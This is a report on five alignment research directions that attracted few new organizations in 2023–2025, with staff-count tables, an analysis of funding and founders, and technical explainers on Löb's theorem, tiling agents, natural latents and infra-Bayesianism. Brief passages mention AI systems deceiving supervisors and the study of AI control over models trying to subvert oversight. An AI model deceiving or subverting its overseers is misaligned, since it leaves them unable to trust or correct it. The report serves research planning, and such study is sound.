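# Alignment research directions that attracted few new organizations, 2023–2025

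## The five directions, and three explanations for the gap

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists thirteen reasons this is difficult, including that human values are complex and hard to specify, that a goal learned in training may not carry over to new circumstances, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could deceive its supervisors.

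In much alignment work, developers train a model, look at how it behaves, and correct it with more training. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, estimates that this work occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff (FTEs), most of them inside AI companies. The approach relies on some optimistic assumptions, including that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and that a model will struggle to deceive people on its first attempt.

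Many new AI safety organizations opened between 2023 and 2025, and most worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), language-model safety, security, or evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do). Few took up five other research directions: agent foundations, the theory of scalable oversight, eliciting latent knowledge, multi-agent safety, and value-learning theory.

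### The five directions

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and self-modification are. One of its questions is what would keep an agent's goals intact if the agent could rewrite itself. People face a small version of this problem when they restrict their own future choices. For example, a student might give her phone to a flatmate before exam week because she knows she will later want it back.

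Scalable oversight covers methods for people to judge the work of AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. A homeowner who cannot read a wiring diagram can still hire a second electrician to look for faults in the first one's work, then listen to them argue. Debate, a prominent proposal in this direction, works similarly. It depends on true claims being easier to defend convincingly than false ones, and theoretical work on debate studies when that holds.

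Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even when people cannot check. Suppose a mechanic sees that the brake pads are worn but writes "no faults" on the sheet because customers like good news. The car's owner cannot inspect the brakes, so she needs a way to find out what the mechanic knows.

Multi-agent safety is the study of risks that arise from interaction between AI systems, even if each is safe alone. For example, when an accident blocks a motorway, every driver's navigation app may recommend the same side road. Each recommendation is sensible by itself, but the side road jams because too many drivers take it.

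Value learning tries to infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that an AI can act on it. These inferences can be wrong. For example, a film service may infer that a customer who watches until two in the morning loves late films, when she wishes she had gone to bed. Theorists study how much behaviour can reveal about what people want, given that people often act against their own wishes.

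These directions overlap. ELK is partly an oversight problem, since a supervisor with access to all of the model's latent knowledge would be much harder to fool. Arb Research groups debate with other methods that use AI to supervise AI, but classifies proofs about such methods as theory. Counts of people or organizations by direction depend on classification choices like these.

### What a new organization is, and why founding matters

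In this report, a new organization is one that opened between 2023 and 2025 with its own staff, budget and leadership. This excludes grants to individuals, which pay one person for a fixed time, and fellowships, which train a cohort for some months before the fellows look for jobs. It also excludes university groups. They may have a leader and several staff, but the university employs them and the group depends on the professor who runs it. Teams inside companies are excluded too, because they work on what the company chooses to pay for.

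A host institution is a company, university or government body that houses a line of work but exists mainly for other purposes. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that opened in 2023, chiefly to test AI models. It later became the home of work on what Arb Research calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would succeed if it had enough good data, training time and model capacity. Arb estimates that five to ten full-time equivalents do this work, and it names AISI as the funder. The alignment theorists who joined AISI added researchers to the direction without adding an organization.

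Some cases are borderline. A project with no legal entity of its own may have a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for it. A sponsored project with paid staff and its own leader functions as an organization in everything but legal form, while two friends sharing a grant for six months do not.

Marius Hobbhahn argued for founding more organizations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), shortly after starting one himself, Apollo Research. He conceded that it is normally better to join an existing organization and grow it from within, but he thought the existing ones were expanding too slowly to absorb their applicants. He considered independent research on short grants a poor substitute, because few people with families or established careers will accept the risk, and many people work better in a team. An organization can also hire someone who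 needs several months of training before contributing, as firms in other industries routinely do, and it gives junior researchers a place to learn to lead.

Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 able candidates for each open place. The low figure includes only people who could contribute within a month of being hired, while the high one adds those who would need up to half a year and a good mentor. He says he based these numbers only on his impressions from hiring rounds and rejected applicants.

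*There should be more alignment driven startups* describes teams that have completed projects together as "organizational capital", which the field can turn to new problems as they come up. A host can also provide such a team, but the host decides how long the team lasts. According to the same essay, OpenAI never gave its safety team the resources it had promised. Arb found in 2025 that OpenAI had named no successor to Superalignment, the team it had set up two years earlier to work on controlling systems more capable than people.

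An independent organization can raise its own money from philanthropists, governments or venture capitalists. Hobbhahn warns that taking venture capital brings an obligation to build a product eventually. A company selling interpretability software can manage that, but a theorem about self-modifying agents has no obvious customer, so founders in the more theoretical directions would have had fewer funders to approach.

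A common objection is that the field lacks good research agendas, and that new organizations would form if it had them. Hobbhahn replies that a new team can start by replicating or extending other people's work and develop its own ideas after a year or so. That seems right for experimental work. A new interpretability group, for example, can learn by rerunning a published experiment on a different model. Agent foundations has much less to rerun, because choosing the right question is a large part of the job, so the objection is stronger for these directions than for AI safety as a whole.

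### Few organizations, few researchers, and neglect

A shortage of new organizations, a shortage of researchers, and neglect (too few people for the problem's importance) are different things that are easy to confuse. Suppose that in 2022 sixty engineers study the safety of lift cables, all of them at four universities and one manufacturer. By 2025 the same five institutions employ 180, and everyone who knows the subject agrees that 150 would be plenty. The workforce has tripled and the problem has more people than it needs, although nobody has founded a new organization. Conversely, a direction with five new organizations of two people each has ten researchers, which is far too few if the problem needs two hundred.

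Some of the muddle comes from the word "neglected". *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that some people use it for a problem that receives few resources and others for a problem that receives fewer than it should. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours uses it in the plain quantitative sense. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one more person or dollar does is the product of three terms:

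good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra person)

80,000 Hours judges a problem by its scale, solvability and neglectedness. One more researcher enlarges a field of 10 by 10% but a field of 500 by only 0.2%, so if scale and solvability were equal, the newcomer would do fifty times as much good in the small field. They seldom are, and a field may be crowded because work there gets results. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health but has only a tiny number of institutes working on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

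Arb Research estimates that about 10 FTEs work on the theory of aligning multiple AI systems, another 10 to 15 on practical tools for the same purpose, 20 to 40 on latent knowledge, and 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and AI. The figures are rough, because Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Even so, these groups are small compared with the 500 or more people who adjust existing models, so these directions do seem to have few people as well as few organizations.

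Whether there are too few people is a harder question, and the answer depends on whether one counts everyone working on a problem or only those working on a particular approach to it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes this distinction in its title. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* counts 24 research agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values and 26 on the danger of a superintelligence fooling its supervisors. Neither problem is short of attention, but a particular approach to one of them, such as value-learning theory, could still have almost nobody working on it.

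### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations for why so few new organizations formed come up repeatedly: the work was too hard, it lacked funders, or it lacked founders. Host institutions may also have taken up the work, in which case the gap was smaller than the number of organizations suggests. Each of these four possibilities would leave different evidence.

Tractability is how much progress an added unit of money or labour produces. The clearest sign of low tractability would be a group that still has funding but chooses to stop, citing lack of progress. A group that closes when its grant runs out is much weaker evidence. Even a voluntary stop is ambiguous, because researchers may believe that the problem would take thirty years to solve and that they have only five. A funder who expects slower progress in AI could reasonably disagree about how much time is available.

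If a lack of funders explains the gap, credible teams should have applied for money and failed to get it. Every funder turns down weak applications, so these teams would need a record in the direction, a plan, and someone able to run the organization. Hobbhahn suggested in 2023 that the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors, had reduced the money available, and that earlier disappointments had made the remaining funders cautious. He also described a possible stand-off in which funders wait for good proposals while would-be founders see funding shrink and hold back. Nobody would then apply, so a search for rejected teams would find none even though money was part of the cause.

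A shortage of founders would leave funding unclaimed because no one could build a team to use it. Running an organization takes different skills from doing research, and Hobbhahn thought that people with both might be rare. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helped build the MATS research training programme, blames the field's incentives, which in his view give researchers more status and better pay than people who build institutions. Both men acknowledge that they are founders arguing for the importance of founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotes about the difficulty of finding founders but no systematic data to confirm or refute them.

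Kidd complains that calls for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, technically allowed new organizations to apply but emphasized individual contributors. If few founders answered such a call, that would be weak evidence that few existed.

If existing organizations took up the work, the number of staff in a direction should have grown while the number of organizations stayed the same. Debate may fit this pattern, since the people Arb lists under it mostly work at Google DeepMind and AISI, but a list for a single year cannot show growth. Existing organizations may also have caused a shortage of founders. Hobbhahn observed that the big AI companies usually hire the people with enough experience to lead an agenda, who then rarely start anything of their own. A direction could therefore have growing teams at existing organizations while funding for new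 ones went unclaimed for lack of founders.

Some early evidence suggests that the five directions may have attracted few new organizations for different reasons. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether about $10 million over two years would buy significant, measurable progress. ELK scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability, while metrics and evaluations for multi-agent systems scored 4.43 and 4.14. These scores are weak evidence, because each is an average of only seven or eight ratings and a two-year horizon disadvantages slow theoretical research. Still, they suggest that difficulty could plausibly explain why there are so few ELK organizations, but that it is a poor explanation for why there are so few in multi-agent safety.

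## How many new organizations took up these directions, and what the count misses

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) lists the technical AI safety organizations he could find as of September 2025, with each one's founding year, research category, and estimated number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). He estimates that the technical side of the field grew from about 300 FTEs in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Thirty of the listed organizations opened between 2023 and 2025, and together they have about 243 FTEs.

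| Category | New bodies, 2023–2025 | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Interpretability | 7 | 65 |
| Language-model safety | 6 | 20 |
| AI security | 4 | 18 |
| Value learning | 1 | 3 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 1 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |
| All other categories | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 30 | 243 |

Only three of the 30 have a label that matches one of the five directions. Orthogonal (agent foundations) has 1 FTE, and the Meaning Alignment Institute (value learning) and Softmax (multi-agent alignment) have 3 each. Together they have 7 of the 243 FTEs, or 2.9%.

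The other two directions have no category of their own. McAleese puts scalable oversight in a miscellaneous group that he describes as mostly empirical. The new organizations in that group are the London Initiative for AI Safety and LawZero. His category for theoretical safety research has only one member, the Alignment Research Center, which opened in 2021.

Organizations that opened before 2023 had a larger share of their staff in these directions than newer ones did. The table lists 386 FTEs at the older organizations, of which 29 (7.5%) are in agent foundations, multi-agent alignment or theoretical research. Ten of the 29 were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical work McAleese treats as having ended in 2024. He also lists MIRI as an advocacy group among non-technical organizations. Without MIRI and two organizations that closed, the older share falls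 to 19 of 361 (5.3%), still nearly twice the share among the new organizations.

Four of the 30 are not strictly new organizations. Shi Feng's group (3 FTEs) belongs to George Washington University, and another entry is a safety team inside Meta (5). The UK's AISI (50) and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 1) are government bodies with wider purposes. Leaving these four out gives 26 organizations with 184 FTEs and raises the share to 3.8%, almost entirely because AISI is so large.

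The numbers are so small that the date assigned to one organization can change the result considerably. Dovetail Research, an agent foundations group with 5 FTEs, is not counted because McAleese dates it to 2022. If he had dated it to 2023, agent foundations would have 6 FTEs in new organizations instead of 1, and the overall share would be 12 of 248, or 4.8%.

### Organizations whose labels are doubtful

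McAleese gives each organization a single category, which works badly for large ones. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, though Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams there, and all 50 of AISI's count as evaluations. Arb estimates that five to ten people work on asymptotic guarantees, which is mostly oversight theory, and these are largely AISI staff. Moving five to ten people from evaluations to the five directions would raise the directions' share to between 5% and 7%. They would probably also be the largest group of theorists that any of the 30 organizations employs in these directions.

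Six smaller cases depend on what the organization does.

Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), which has 5 full-time-equivalent staff, is labeled "interdisciplinary" but belongs in multi-agent safety. Arb Research lists it under the theory of aligning multiple AIs and under work that treats markets, institutions and cultures as things to align, alongside individual AI systems.

Cadenza Labs (3 FTEs) builds lie detectors for language models, a problem close to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) but slightly easier. A lie detector could flag a mechanic's report as dishonest without identifying whether the brakes or the steering are worn, whereas ELK aims to identify the fault itself. Arb also lists an ELK software package and names its lead author, Walter Laurito, alongside Cadenza as a lie-detection researcher. This seems enough to count Cadenza under ELK.

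The case for counting Timaeus (8 FTEs) and Simplex (2) as agent foundations groups is weaker. Both grew out of theoretical work, but McAleese lists them under interpretability. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning systems generalize, to find the structures that form in a network during training. Simplex looks for simple geometric patterns in how trained models represent their beliefs. Agent foundations also studies beliefs, so Simplex has some claim to be included. But both groups apply their mathematics to existing networks and can test it by experiment, which most agent foundations researchers cannot do. They belong in a count of new organizations that did any theory, but not in a count of agent foundations groups.

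LawZero (10 FTEs) and ARIA (1) belong to a different effort, which aims to build AI systems whose safety people can establish in advance. In guaranteed-safe AI, a system's outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification, given a model of the world. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would predict and explain without pursuing goals, and could check the actions that other AI systems propose. This checking is a form of oversight, so LawZero could arguably be included. But Arb Research points out that guaranteed-safe AI does not require solving ELK, and it treats the approach as separate from debate.

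*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) divides the field differently, grouping guaranteed-safe AI and agent foundations under "safety by design" because both are attempts to find something intrinsically safer than today's deep learning. ARIA would count under that scheme. The paper also reports that ARIA is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, so a single FTE is a poor measure of how much research ARIA supports.

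The share on successively broader readings is as follows.

| Bodies included | Number of bodies | FTEs | Share of 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, Meaning Alignment Institute, Softmax | 3 | 7 | 2.9% |
| The above, plus ACS and Cadenza Labs | 5 | 15 | 6.2% |
| The above, plus Timaeus and Simplex | 7 | 25 | 10.3% |
| The above, plus LawZero and ARIA | 9 | 36 | 14.8% |

The 6.2% figure is the most defensible. On that reading, multi-agent safety has 8 FTEs in new organizations, ELK and value learning have 3 each, agent foundations has 1, and the theory of scalable oversight has none. The broadest reading is five times the narrowest, but 18 of the 29 FTEs it adds are at LawZero and Timaeus, neither of which works mainly on any of the five directions.

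Even the narrow reading may overcount new organizations in value learning. According to Arb Research, the Meaning Alignment Institute wants AI to act as a good participant in human practices, and rejects aligning it to goals or utility functions written down separately. The institute stays in the count because it studies what people value. If value learning were limited to inferring preferences from behaviour, it would have no new organizations.

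### Errors and omissions in the table

When a commenter asked how he had found the organizations, McAleese said that he had used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and had then visited each organization's website to estimate its staff. He also thanks Ryan Kidd for data. A search of this kind finds organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, but it can easily miss a small group with a technical name and a plain website. For instance, McAleese has no row for Full Stack Alignment, a project that Arb Research lists among those working on multi-agent theory.

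The most detailed criticism came from a commenter at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley. The table gives CHAI 10 FTEs, but he put the number of technical safety staff at about 18. If every organization were undercounted by the same proportion, the shares would not change. If only Orthogonal, Softmax and the Meaning Alignment Institute were undercounted by that proportion, their combined share would rise from 2.9% to about 5%. There were also overcounts. A separate table of non-technical organizations gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but someone from the centre said that perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing advanced AI.

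The CHAI commenter also thought that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organizations, and that many people who work on AI safety are elsewhere. McAleese agreed. The count clearly omits Chinese groups, including one in Beijing that openly describes its work as AI safety and superalignment. It also omits academics who work on safety full-time but don't call it that. Omitting them probably matters most for multi-agent safety and value learning, which borrow from game theory and reinforcement learning, subjects universities taught long before AI safety was a field. A professor studying how algorithms learn to collude on prices may never appear in a search for AI safety organizations. Including such people would make these directions look better staffed, but it would add few new organizations, since most of them work for universities.

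The totals do not agree either. In the text, McAleese gives 70 technical organizations with 629 FTEs. The table has 69 rows that add up to 629 FTEs, but its total row gives 645. A missing row with 16 FTEs would explain the table's total, but not the one in the text. If that organization exists and opened after 2022, it would be the fifth-largest new one. A theory group of that size would be hard to overlook, so the missing organization is unlikely to be one. The non-technical totals also differ, with 49 organizations in the text and 45 in the table's total row.

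None of this changes the main result. The five directions would account for even a tenth of the staff at new organizations only if the search had missed about 20 FTEs working on them and nobody working on anything else.

### How many people work on these directions anywhere

Arb Research estimated the number of staff working on each research agenda, rather than at each organization. These estimates give a rough check on how much work happens outside new organizations.

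In agent foundations, Arb estimates 1 to 10 FTEs for each of three agendas: tiling agents, the study of how a system could modify itself and keep its goals; natural abstractions, a theory of the concepts that different minds would share; and an attempt to describe an AI's goals without reference to the hardware it runs on. It estimates another 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda, for a total of 6 to 33. The general entry for agent foundations lists eight names but gives no estimate.

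The theory of scalable oversight has the 5 to 10 FTEs working on asymptotic guarantees, but Arb gives no figure for debate. ELK has the 20 to 40 people working on latent knowledge, plus 1 to 10 on heuristic explanations, a formal way of explaining a network's behaviour that might predict when an unusual input will make it do something extreme. Multi-agent theory and tools together have 20 to 25 people. Value learning is hard to count because Arb gives no estimate for assistance games, in which an AI helps a person while still unsure what the person wants. Its nearest figure, 20 to 70 for safe reinforcement learning, also covers much other work.

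Leaving out value learning, the four directions have between 52 and 118 FTEs. New organizations account for 15 FTEs on the 6.2% reading, including those in value learning. Even if all 15 are compared with the lower total of 52, fewer than a third of the people in these directions work at a new organization. The true proportion could be a little higher, because Arb lists some people under several agendas. For example, Lewis Hammond, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld appear under both multi-agent theory and multi-agent tools.

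The ranges often span a factor of ten, so they support only crude comparisons. Arb also says its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. The review therefore probably underestimates the more theoretical directions. A commenter from the company AE Studio found that the review had given three of the company's publications invented titles, which Arb then corrected. These errors do not affect the staff numbers, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single entry.

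Arb counts more than 500 FTEs on iterative alignment, while McAleese counts only 90 technical safety staff across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Arb's figure covers the teams who adjust models after their initial training, with the qualification "in some sense". Many of those people would describe their job as making a product work well. Counting them as part of AI safety makes the field look hundreds of people larger, but doesn't change the small number who work on tiling agents.

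A more recent proposal for insuring AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), suggests that no more than fifty people worldwide study emergent multi-agent failures full-time. It gives no count to support this guess. As an upper limit, the figure is compatible with Arb's 20 to 25, but it doesn't show whether the number has grown.

### What the AI companies published

AI companies could have done this research themselves, in which case a lack of new organizations would matter less. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the best-fitting of 11 categories. Four categories accounted for 69 of the 80: improving human feedback (31), mechanistic interpretability (19), robustness (10) and safety evaluations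 (9).

Delaney and colleagues found no papers mainly about multi-agent safety. They found two on safety by design, a category that covers agent foundations, guaranteed-safe AI and human brain emulation, and three on honest AI, which includes ELK, lie detection and several other methods. Value learning has no category of its own. One of its main ideas is an AI that tries to do what a person wants while uncertain what that is, and they mention this under power-seeking, which also had three papers.

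Scalable oversight is harder to judge. The largest category, improving human feedback, includes debate but also ordinary training on people's ratings of chatbot answers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use, which debate was not. The 31 papers are therefore poor evidence that companies were working on oversight theory.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety understates what companies were doing. Delaney and colleagues looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for titles containing safety-related words. If a paper was not on a company's website, they counted it only if its first author worked at the company. They note that this method excluded Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind built to study cooperation and similar behaviour among several agents. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent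 research, although the team did not describe its work as safety.

The search also missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output, according to Arthur Conmy, who knew the area and checked the data for it. He reported this in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that linked to the mapping. Adding the missing papers would make the theoretical directions an even smaller share of the total.

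A larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and added Meta, Microsoft and several universities. It found that the companies' work concentrated on aligning and testing models. Because its categories differ from those of the earlier count, its results do not show whether the companies continued to neglect multi-agent safety or agent foundations after July 2024.

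Delaney and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to pursue multi-agent safety and safety by design, among other areas. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because companies can take up a subject quickly. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its supervisors, also had no papers in their data. A year later, Arb Research listed 22 publications on control and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those working on it. McAleese lists only one new organization under control, Luthien, with one full-time equivalent employee.

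## Agent foundations

In the usual mathematical model, a rational agent is separate from the world it acts on. The agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be, predicts what each available action would lead to, and takes the action with the best expected result. A chess program comes close to this model because it is outside the game, it has all the rules, and no move can change its code. An AI system that runs on an office computer, among people who may upgrade it or switch it off, fits much less well. Agent foundations researchers want a theory that covers such systems too.

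Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described many of the difficulties in 2018 under the name "embedded agency". An agent inside the world cannot hold a complete model of it, because the model would have to contain the agent, including the model. The agent can also have trouble comparing its options. Suppose a program chooses between two roads by considering what would happen if it took each one. If it can read its own source code, it might work out in advance which road it will take. Supposing that it takes the other road would then contradict something it can prove. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could "prove" that the other road leads off a cliff.

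Standard probability theory also cannot represent uncertainty about logical facts, because it assumes that an agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, which nobody does. A sensible person might say that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is "probably not" prime, but the standard theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 because the answer follows from the axioms of arithmetic. In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Many sensible properties follow from this condition, but the algorithm is far too slow to use on any interesting problem.

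### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a replacement needs some way to decide whether the result will be safe. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski calls his work on this the tiling agents programme, and describes it as the question of when agents will preserve properties such as safety if they can modify themselves. The successor could differ from its builder in everything except the preserved property. The hard case is a successor at least as intelligent as its builder, because the builder cannot predict it in detail and has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

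Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the central obstacle in 2013. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The notation □P means "T proves P". Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so □P is itself a statement of arithmetic that can appear in T's proofs.

The agent follows a cautious rule: it acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It now considers switching on a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The successor will take an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs one more step:

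□(b is safe) → b is safe

Anyone who trusts T will accept this, but the agent's rule requires T to prove it. In 1955, Martin Löb showed exactly when T can prove it.

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only if it can already prove P. The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". A standard construction gives such a sentence for any P.

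1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. By construction, T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.
3. If there is a proof of L in T, there is also a proof of □L → P (by step 2) and a proof of □L (because T can check the proof of L). Together they give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
4. From steps 1 and 3, T proves □L → P.
5. By step 2, that is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
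6. T can check the proof it has just produced, so T proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

If T could prove the agent's missing step for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and the cautious rule would forbid nothing. So if T is a useful guide to safety, it cannot prove the missing step for every action. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. If T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

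Adding the missing step as an axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting larger system, T₁, proves that T is reliable about safety but not that T₁ itself is. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system. An agent that starts a hundred levels up can have a hundred generations of successors, each less able than its predecessor to justify building another. Adding an axiom that the enlarged system's own proofs are reliable is worse, because by Löb's theorem the system would then prove that everything is safe.

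Later work has found partial solutions. Some constructions avoid the need for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its predecessor, but they permit endless procrastination. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point can prove that its successor will press it, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

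Logical induction avoids the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to self-trust by using probabilities instead of certainty. If a logical inductor learns that its future self will give a statement a probability above 90%, then in the long run it will give the statement roughly 90% or more now. This result holds only in the limit of long reasoning and covers only beliefs, while an agent deciding today whether to switch on a successor needs a result about actions.

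James Payor, an independent researcher, found a close relative of Löb's theorem that applies to trust between different agents. If T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The proof starts from the fact that P implies □P → P, so □P implies □(□P → P), which implies P by assumption. T therefore proves □P → P, so it also proves □(□P → P), and P follows. Andrew Critch used the lemma in 2023 to show how a group of programs can cooperate. If P is "everyone cooperates" and each program cooperates on finding a proof that □P → P, the lemma guarantees that they all cooperate.

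Demski wants to use tiling results to find conditions under which AI systems would preserve their own safety properties and to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI. The existing theorems are about idealized reasoners, and neither goal is close to being met for a system that learns from data and runs on limited hardware.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study whether two minds that learned about the world separately will have concepts in common. If an AI has no concept corresponding to "person" or "harm", people will struggle to tell it what to avoid.

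Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden quantity Λ a natural latent of two observations X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ (mediation) and each of them separately determines Λ (redundancy). For example, suppose the two observations are the two halves of a long series of tosses of a bent coin, and Λ is the coin's bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from seeing the first, and either half is enough to estimate the bias.

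The main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the observations but may explain them differently. If Alice's concept Λ satisfies mediation and Bob's concept M satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines M. The proof is very short in the exact case. By redundancy, Bob can calculate M from either X₁ or X₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two calculations are too. Since they always give the same answer, M must be independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ fixes its value. If both concepts satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, so the agents can translate in both directions.

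Real concepts satisfy such conditions only roughly, and the theorem allows for that:

H(M | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(M | X₁) + H(M | X₂)

The left side is Bob's uncertainty about M once he knows Λ. The terms on the right measure how far mediation and redundancy fail, so small failures cause only a small loss in translation.

The main criticism is that the concepts people most need to share with an AI may not be natural latents. The temperature of a gas probably is one, since any large sample of the gas reveals it, but fairness is a less promising candidate. The theorem also assumes that the two agents predict equally well, which would not be true of a person and a much more capable AI. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, without further assumptions about the other mind, these are the most general conditions that can guarantee a translation. That is a good defence of the definition, but only a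 study of actual minds and trained networks could show that fairness meets it.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The goal of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to prove guarantees about what an agent will learn. Ordinary Bayesian learning gives such guarantees when the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent smaller than its world cannot rely on this, because it cannot store a full description of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

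Suppose a cyclist can take the canal path, which always takes 30 minutes, or the main road, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 45 when jammed. She knows only that the chance of a jam is between 10% and 50%. At worst, the main road averages 32.5 minutes, so she takes the canal path. If she later learns that the chance is never above 30%, the worst average falls to 27.5 minutes and she switches to the main road.

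In 2024, Kosoy studied a repeated version of this choice. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, each with an unknown set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen option's set. For certain classes of these problems, Kosoy gave an algorithm and proved an upper limit on its regret, the amount by which it falls short of what an agent who knew the sets from the start could guarantee. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

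Critics of worst-case planning have long objected that it makes an agent pass up excellent opportunities because of remote dangers. Defenders reply that the agent is pessimistic only about the possibilities its hypothesis leaves open. That range narrows as the agent learns, so its choices become bolder.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends infra-Bayesianism to agents that regard themselves as one of the many computations the universe runs. In the original version of physicalism, an agent's values cannot treat running any computation as bad, so the agent could not prefer that a simulation of someone in agony never be run. Kosoy pointed out this restriction herself, and it is a serious one for a theory meant to describe human values.

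### Embedded universal agents

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and chooses actions that maximize expected reward. It is a standard example of an agent separate from its environment, because AIXI itself is not computable and so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Critics have long said that AIXI would destroy its own hardware, for example by dropping an anvil on it.

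In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter formalized several of these familiar complaints and proved that the failures occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that looks like a natural fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Guarantees for such predictions cover only the history that occurs, so an agent that never takes the stairs may hold false beliefs about them forever, and those beliefs may be why it never takes them.

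No machine could run AIXI, so its defects may not matter for systems people can build. Modern AI systems are neural networks with limited memory, and they may fail in quite different ways. Researchers in Hutter's tradition can reasonably reply that more computing power will not fix a flaw that persists even when computing power is unlimited. But nobody has shown that the agents companies train resemble these ideal agents closely enough to inherit their flaws. The approach has also produced positive results. In another paper from 2025, Wyeth and Hutter, with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, constructed a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs about the class. Agents in it can model others as capable as themselves, and a computer can approximate the construction as closely as one likes.

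### MIRI closes its team

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020, according to its year-end update (MIRI, 2024). During 2021 and 2022 it looked for more promising plans and gave agent foundations what it called "smaller-scale support". In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority but promised to continue various technical programmes. Two months later it announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June.

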